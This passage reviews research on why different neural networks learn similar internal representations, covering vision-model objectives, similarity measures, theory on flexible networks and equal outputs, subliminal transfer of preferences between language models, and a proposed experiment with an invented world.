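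Li and colleagues also compared the strength of the two causes using mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated and grows the better one predicts the other. The mutual information between overlap and CKA was 0.360 when only the data varied, 0.566 when only the task varied and 0.747 when both varied together. They conclude that the combination has the strongest effect. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because mutual information is high for any reliable relation, including a negative one. For two of the image collections, CKA on familiar kinds of image fell as the networks came to share more classes. The three values also come from different mixtures of models and datasets.

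Even the pairs with no training examples in common didn't have independent data. Their examples came from the same collection, so both networks could learn any quirk that ran through it. Large language models usually have much more in common. Li and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Jamba is the hybrid with Mamba layers, so even a model with a different architecture may not have different training data.

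### Objective and architecture in vision models

Li and colleagues could not compare the effect of architecture with that of the data or task, because both networks in each pair had the same architecture. Vision models are more suitable for this, because developers train them with several different objectives. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) studied 64 vision models on 23 sets of images in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*.

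Ciernik and colleagues measured whether the similarity between models on one set of images predicts their similarity on another. The comparison is consistent if, for example, model A is more similar to model B than to model C on both photographs of flowers and medical images. For each set of images, they calculated the similarity (CKA) of every pair of models, then correlated the scores from each set with those from every other. The average correlation was 0.756.

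Consistency depended mainly on the training objective. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, for example by giving similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph. It was lowest for comparisons involving models trained to classify labelled images, especially when the other model had learned from images and captions. Convolutional networks and Transformers did not differ significantly, though comparisons between the two types were slightly less consistent than those within one type. Model size had a small effect.

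The models trained on images and captions had the most similar representations, whatever their architecture, but the similarities between self-supervised models were the most consistent from one set of images to another. A researcher can therefore use the result to judge when to trust a comparison made on a single set of images, but not to conclude that architecture has no effect on representations.

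The models' objectives were also correlated with their training data. Only models trained on captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effects of objective and data hard to separate. They also found that training on less diverse images noticeably affected consistency, so the small effect of data in their main comparison applies only to large and varied datasets.

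Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, removed this problem by choosing 35 vision models that had all trained on ImageNet-1k, the version with 1,000 classes. They sorted the models into families by architecture and objective and tested how well seven measures of similarity could tell the families apart. They scored each measure by

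d′ = (average within families − average between families) / typical spread

If pairs within a family score 0.8 on average and pairs from different families score 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, *d′* is 3.

| Measure | How it compares two models | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Correlates their tables of distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| CKA | Compares their tables of dot products | 3.91 |
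| Soft matching | Pairs up individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | Rotates one representation to fit the other | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Fits any linear map from one to the other | 2.09 |
| Canonical correlation (two versions) | Finds the most correlated combinations of units | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Some measures compare representations by fitting one to another. Model families differ less on the measures that allow more flexible transformations. Architecture and objective thus affect how a network arranges images, but have less effect on what a linear map can extract. A finding about which distinctions a classifier can read from one model may therefore generalise better than a finding about distances between images. However, the flexible measures could also be too lenient to detect real differences, and Wu and colleagues leave this open.

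Grouping the models by all the measures combined placed self-supervised convolutional networks closer to self-supervised Transformers than to convolutional networks trained on labels. Among models trained on labels, convolutional networks and Transformers formed separate groups, so the effect of architecture may depend on the objective. The grouping is less tidy than the paper's summary suggests, because it also places some self-supervised models with two hybrid designs that combine features of both architectures. The method for combining measures strengthens links between models that already share neighbours, so it probably makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

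### Dimensions that many networks share

*Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) gives a more favourable picture of agreement across architectures. Chen and Bonner broke each network's activity into principal components, the independent directions along which it varies most. For each component, they tested how well a linear combination of another network's units could predict it on new images. They averaged these prediction scores over all the other networks to get the component's universality, which is close to 1 if every network has an equivalent and close to 0 if none does.

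They did this for three sets of trained networks, varying one factor in each. The first set contained 20 copies of one convolutional network, trained from different seeds. The second contained 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. These included convolutional networks, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. The third contained nine networks with the same architecture but different objectives, such as recognising objects, detecting whether an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles.

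The pattern was similar in all three sets. Most components had a universality near zero, even when the networks differed only in their seeds, but nearly all the networks shared a small number of components. These shared components appeared in both early and deep layers, and those in deep layers grouped images by meaning, for example into animals, food and sports.

This is consistent with the finding that architecture and objective affect representations. Networks can share a few directions and still arrange images differently, because a linear prediction ignores how much weight each direction has. Saying that "most components are unique" may also understate how much of their activity the networks share, because a component that hardly varies counts as much as the largest one.

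Chen and Bonner ran the same test on 20 untrained networks and again found some components common to all of them, so universality doesn't have to come from learning. Natural images produce regular patterns even in random filters. They therefore also compared the networks with the brain activity of eight people who had looked at the same photographs. Brain activity predicted the most universal components of trained networks much better than those of untrained networks. People don't learn to see from ImageNet, so this is some evidence that the agreement isn't due only to that collection of photographs. The evidence is limited because brain scans record the combined activity of many cells and may miss finer differences.

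Whether an objective makes models more alike also depends on the measure of similarity, so a claim that it does should name the measure. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, rotated pairs of models' representations into alignment. They then compared the models' vectors for the same input, and the directions from one input to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". For concepts like these, the average similarity between language models was 0.91 for directions but 0.36 for vectors. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model, preserved the similarity of vectors but reduced that of directions. Training a model to copy another's pattern of similarities between inputs had the opposite effect.

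### Why flexible networks might align

These experiments show which factors matter but not how they make networks agree. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) offers a theory for networks so flexible that their architecture hardly restricts what they can learn.

They divide a network into an encoder, which turns each input into a hidden vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into an output. They then follow two training examples whose hidden vectors start close together. If the examples need different outputs, the decoder can't produce both from nearly the same point, so training pushes the vectors apart. If they need the same output and the network already gets one right, it can correct the other by moving its vector towards the first, so the vectors of examples with the same output tend to merge.

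When the starting weights are small, the theory predicts the final distance *d* between the two hidden vectors:

d² = c · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ · ‖y₁ − y₂‖

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are the inputs, *y₁* and *y₂* are the correct outputs, and *c* is a constant that depends on how fast the two parts of the network learn. *d* is zero when the correct outputs are the same, and doubles when the distance between them quadruples. The architecture affects the result only through *c*, so two very different networks should learn arrangements that differ mainly in scale.

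The theory assumes that both parts of the network are smooth, meaning that a small change in input produces a small change in output. It also assumes that the hidden vectors start close together, which requires small starting weights. With large starting weights, the final distances depend on the random start instead. The network must also be flexible enough to adjust each part freely, and the formula covers only two examples at a time.

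After Van Rossem and Saxe fitted the theory's constants to networks of various designs trained on two examples, the theory matched the course of learning well. On handwritten digits, where thousands of examples interact, the predicted distances correlated at 0.70 with the real ones after an adjustment, and at 0.51 when pairs of the same digit were left out. The theory failed for a two-layer network, which merged only one of the two pairs of inputs that had the same answer in a task with four inputs and two answers. A 20-layer network merged both pairs, as predicted. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets, and acknowledge that it leaves out the tendency of many architectures to favour certain solutions.

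If the theory is roughly right, it gives a reason to expect that even an architecture nobody has studied will agree with the others, provided it is flexible and starts from small weights. But everything in the formula except *c* comes from the inputs and the correct outputs, so the theory explains agreement only between networks trained on the same data and task.

### What follows from equal outputs

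Another theoretical argument starts from finished models. If two models make exactly the same predictions, their internal vectors may have to match as well. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that end, as most language models do, by comparing a vector for the input with a vector for each possible output:

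p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here *f(x)* is the model's last hidden vector for the text *x*, *g(y)* is its vector for the token *y*, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a second model, with vectors *f′* and *g′* of the same length, gives every token the same probability after every text. A known theorem shows that their hidden vectors are equal up to a linear map:

1. Choose a reference token *y₀*. Taking the logarithm of *p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)* leaves *f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))*, because the sum cancels.
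2. The two models have equal probabilities, so *f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))* for every token.
3. Choose as many tokens as the vectors have coordinates, and make the differences *g(y) − g(y₀)* the columns of a matrix *L*. Do the same for the second model to get *L′*. Then *Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)*.
4. If *L* has an inverse, *f(x) = Af′(x)*, where *A* is the same matrix for every text.

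The last step needs a condition called diversity, which requires the vectors to vary in every available direction. Language models should satisfy it easily, since they have many more tokens than coordinates. The proof doesn't use how either model computes *f(x)*, so it would apply equally to a Transformer and a state-space model.

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations. Suppose two models are given a photograph of a cat and both assign "cat" a probability of 0.9998. The first assigns 0.00019 to "dog" and 0.00001 to "spaceship", and the second swaps these two values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.0005. But by the first step of the proof, *f(x) · (g(dog) − g(spaceship))* is the logarithm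 of 19, or 2.9, in the first model and −2.9 in the second. The swapped probabilities help to determine the geometry of the representations, even though they are too small to have much effect on the divergence.

The most extreme pair of models that Nielsen and colleagues constructed had almost identical predictions, with a divergence of 0.0001, but almost uncorrelated representations, with an average canonical correlation of 0.001. They found a milder version of this in two trained image classifiers that differed only in their training run. The classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. These networks had only two coordinates for ten classes, which leaves little room for a consistent arrangement, and their predictions differed much more than those of the constructed pair. In separate tests on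 artificial data, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations.

The theorem therefore describes an ideal case. It shows how a common objective could make the last hidden layers of different architectures agree, but in practice something else has to bring the models close enough for that to happen, and equal benchmark scores are far from sufficient. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. Even there, two models have the same ideal predictions only if they learn from the same kind of text, so the problem of common data remains.

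### Starting weights and subliminal learning

Models built from the same base share their starting weights, and research on subliminal learning shows how much can carry over between such models. In a typical experiment, researchers give a language model, the teacher, a preference for some animal. The teacher then writes long lists of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the animal. When they train a second model, the student, on these numbers, it develops the same preference.

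Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and reported it in *Nature* in 2026, after an earlier preprint. It occurred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its preference for owls is *a*, and its output on number lists is *a* + *b*. Raising *a* by 1 in the teacher raises both its preference for owls and its number output by 1. If a student starts from the original weights, ordinary training to match the new number output would raise *a* and *b* by a half each. This also gives the student half of the teacher's increase in preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers. If another student's number output is also *a* + *b* but its preference for owls is *a* − *b*, raising both weights by a half leaves that preference unchanged.

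The general argument works in the same way. Let *d* be the small change that made the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the number outputs. The teacher's outputs have changed by about *Jd*. A student with the same starting weights takes a training step in the direction *JᵀJd*, and

d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the step never moves it away from the teacher. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and there is no such guarantee. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument, that the student must have the same internal links between a bias and the resulting shift in the numbers.

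Later experiments show that common starting weights greatly strengthen the effect but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from two families of small Transformers, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and those students' median gain in percentage points.

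| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
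| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. But the gains were much smaller between different models, and the medians leave out the students who gained nothing. Starting weights mattered more than data order in Pythia, while in OLMo the choice of text seemed to matter slightly more than starting weights. No single factor therefore explains why a model learns best from a copy of itself. Tang and colleagues describe Pythia and OLMo as different architectures, but both are Transformers, so the experiment didn't test a Transformer paired with a state-space model.

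Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, these probabilities include those for the animal's name, so the student gets direct information about the preference. In a related test, they removed animal names from the training signal, and almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

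Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million weights, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that when the teacher prefers an animal, researchers can't tell whether the student has acquired the preference or only the idea of the animal.

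Even so, the results affect how to count independent models. If two models share a base, as Qwen and the DeepSeek model built on it do, finding a feature in both is weak evidence that other models have it. Random seeds also need checking, because Tang and colleagues found that some released Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, and they had to train replacements.

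Checking the training text for overlap is not enough either, because many developers now train models on text written by other models. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random numbers that occurred with the same frequencies. Within the same model, this preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A trait can therefore pass through the frequency of numbers, which nobody would notice by reading the text.

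### Shared text or a shared world

Researchers can give small networks different seeds and data, but they can't make large language models fully independent. Large models need so much text that developers use mostly the same web pages, some of which now contain text from other models. Even if two developers shared no documents, their text would still come from people with similar interests and habits.

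Texts agree partly because they describe the same world, so removing everything they have in common would also remove information about the world that the researcher wants to keep. If every language model places "cat" near "dog", the cause may be that writers often mention them together, but writers do so partly because cats and dogs are alike and live in the same homes. Models learn about the world through shared data, so it is hard to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the world it describes.

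An experiment with an invented world could separate them. Researchers would make up 1,001 towns, give each a random one-token name and place them on a map. A program would write a large text about journeys and distances between the towns. The text would also include lists that always group certain towns together regardless of location, as an alphabetical list does. The researchers would make two maps and two sets of lists, and the program would write a text for each of the four combinations, mentioning every town equally often. The researchers would train several architectures on each text from several seeds, then compare each town's ten nearest neighbours across models. Unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours.

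| What the two models share | What an overlap well above 1 per cent would mean |
|---|---|
| The map, but not the lists | They agree because of the world the text describes |
| The lists, but not the map | They agree because of a habit of the text |
| Only the architecture | They agree because of their design |

To test generalisation directly, the researchers would leave one architecture out of the study and write down their predictions for it before training it. If models agreed mainly when they had the same map, the researchers could expect the new architecture to learn the map even from text with unfamiliar lists. If agreement depended on the lists, they could expect this only if its training text had the same kind of lists.

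Fu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments come close to this design. Addition is the same in base 10 and base 15, but their models developed different cycles in each, so the cycles depend on notation as well as arithmetic. Training a model on ordinary text wouldn't reveal this, because nearly everyone writes numbers in base 10. With real text, researchers can sometimes change the notation or the choice of documents, but they can't collect text about a different world. If models still agree after every change researchers can make, the agreement could still come from habits all human writers share.
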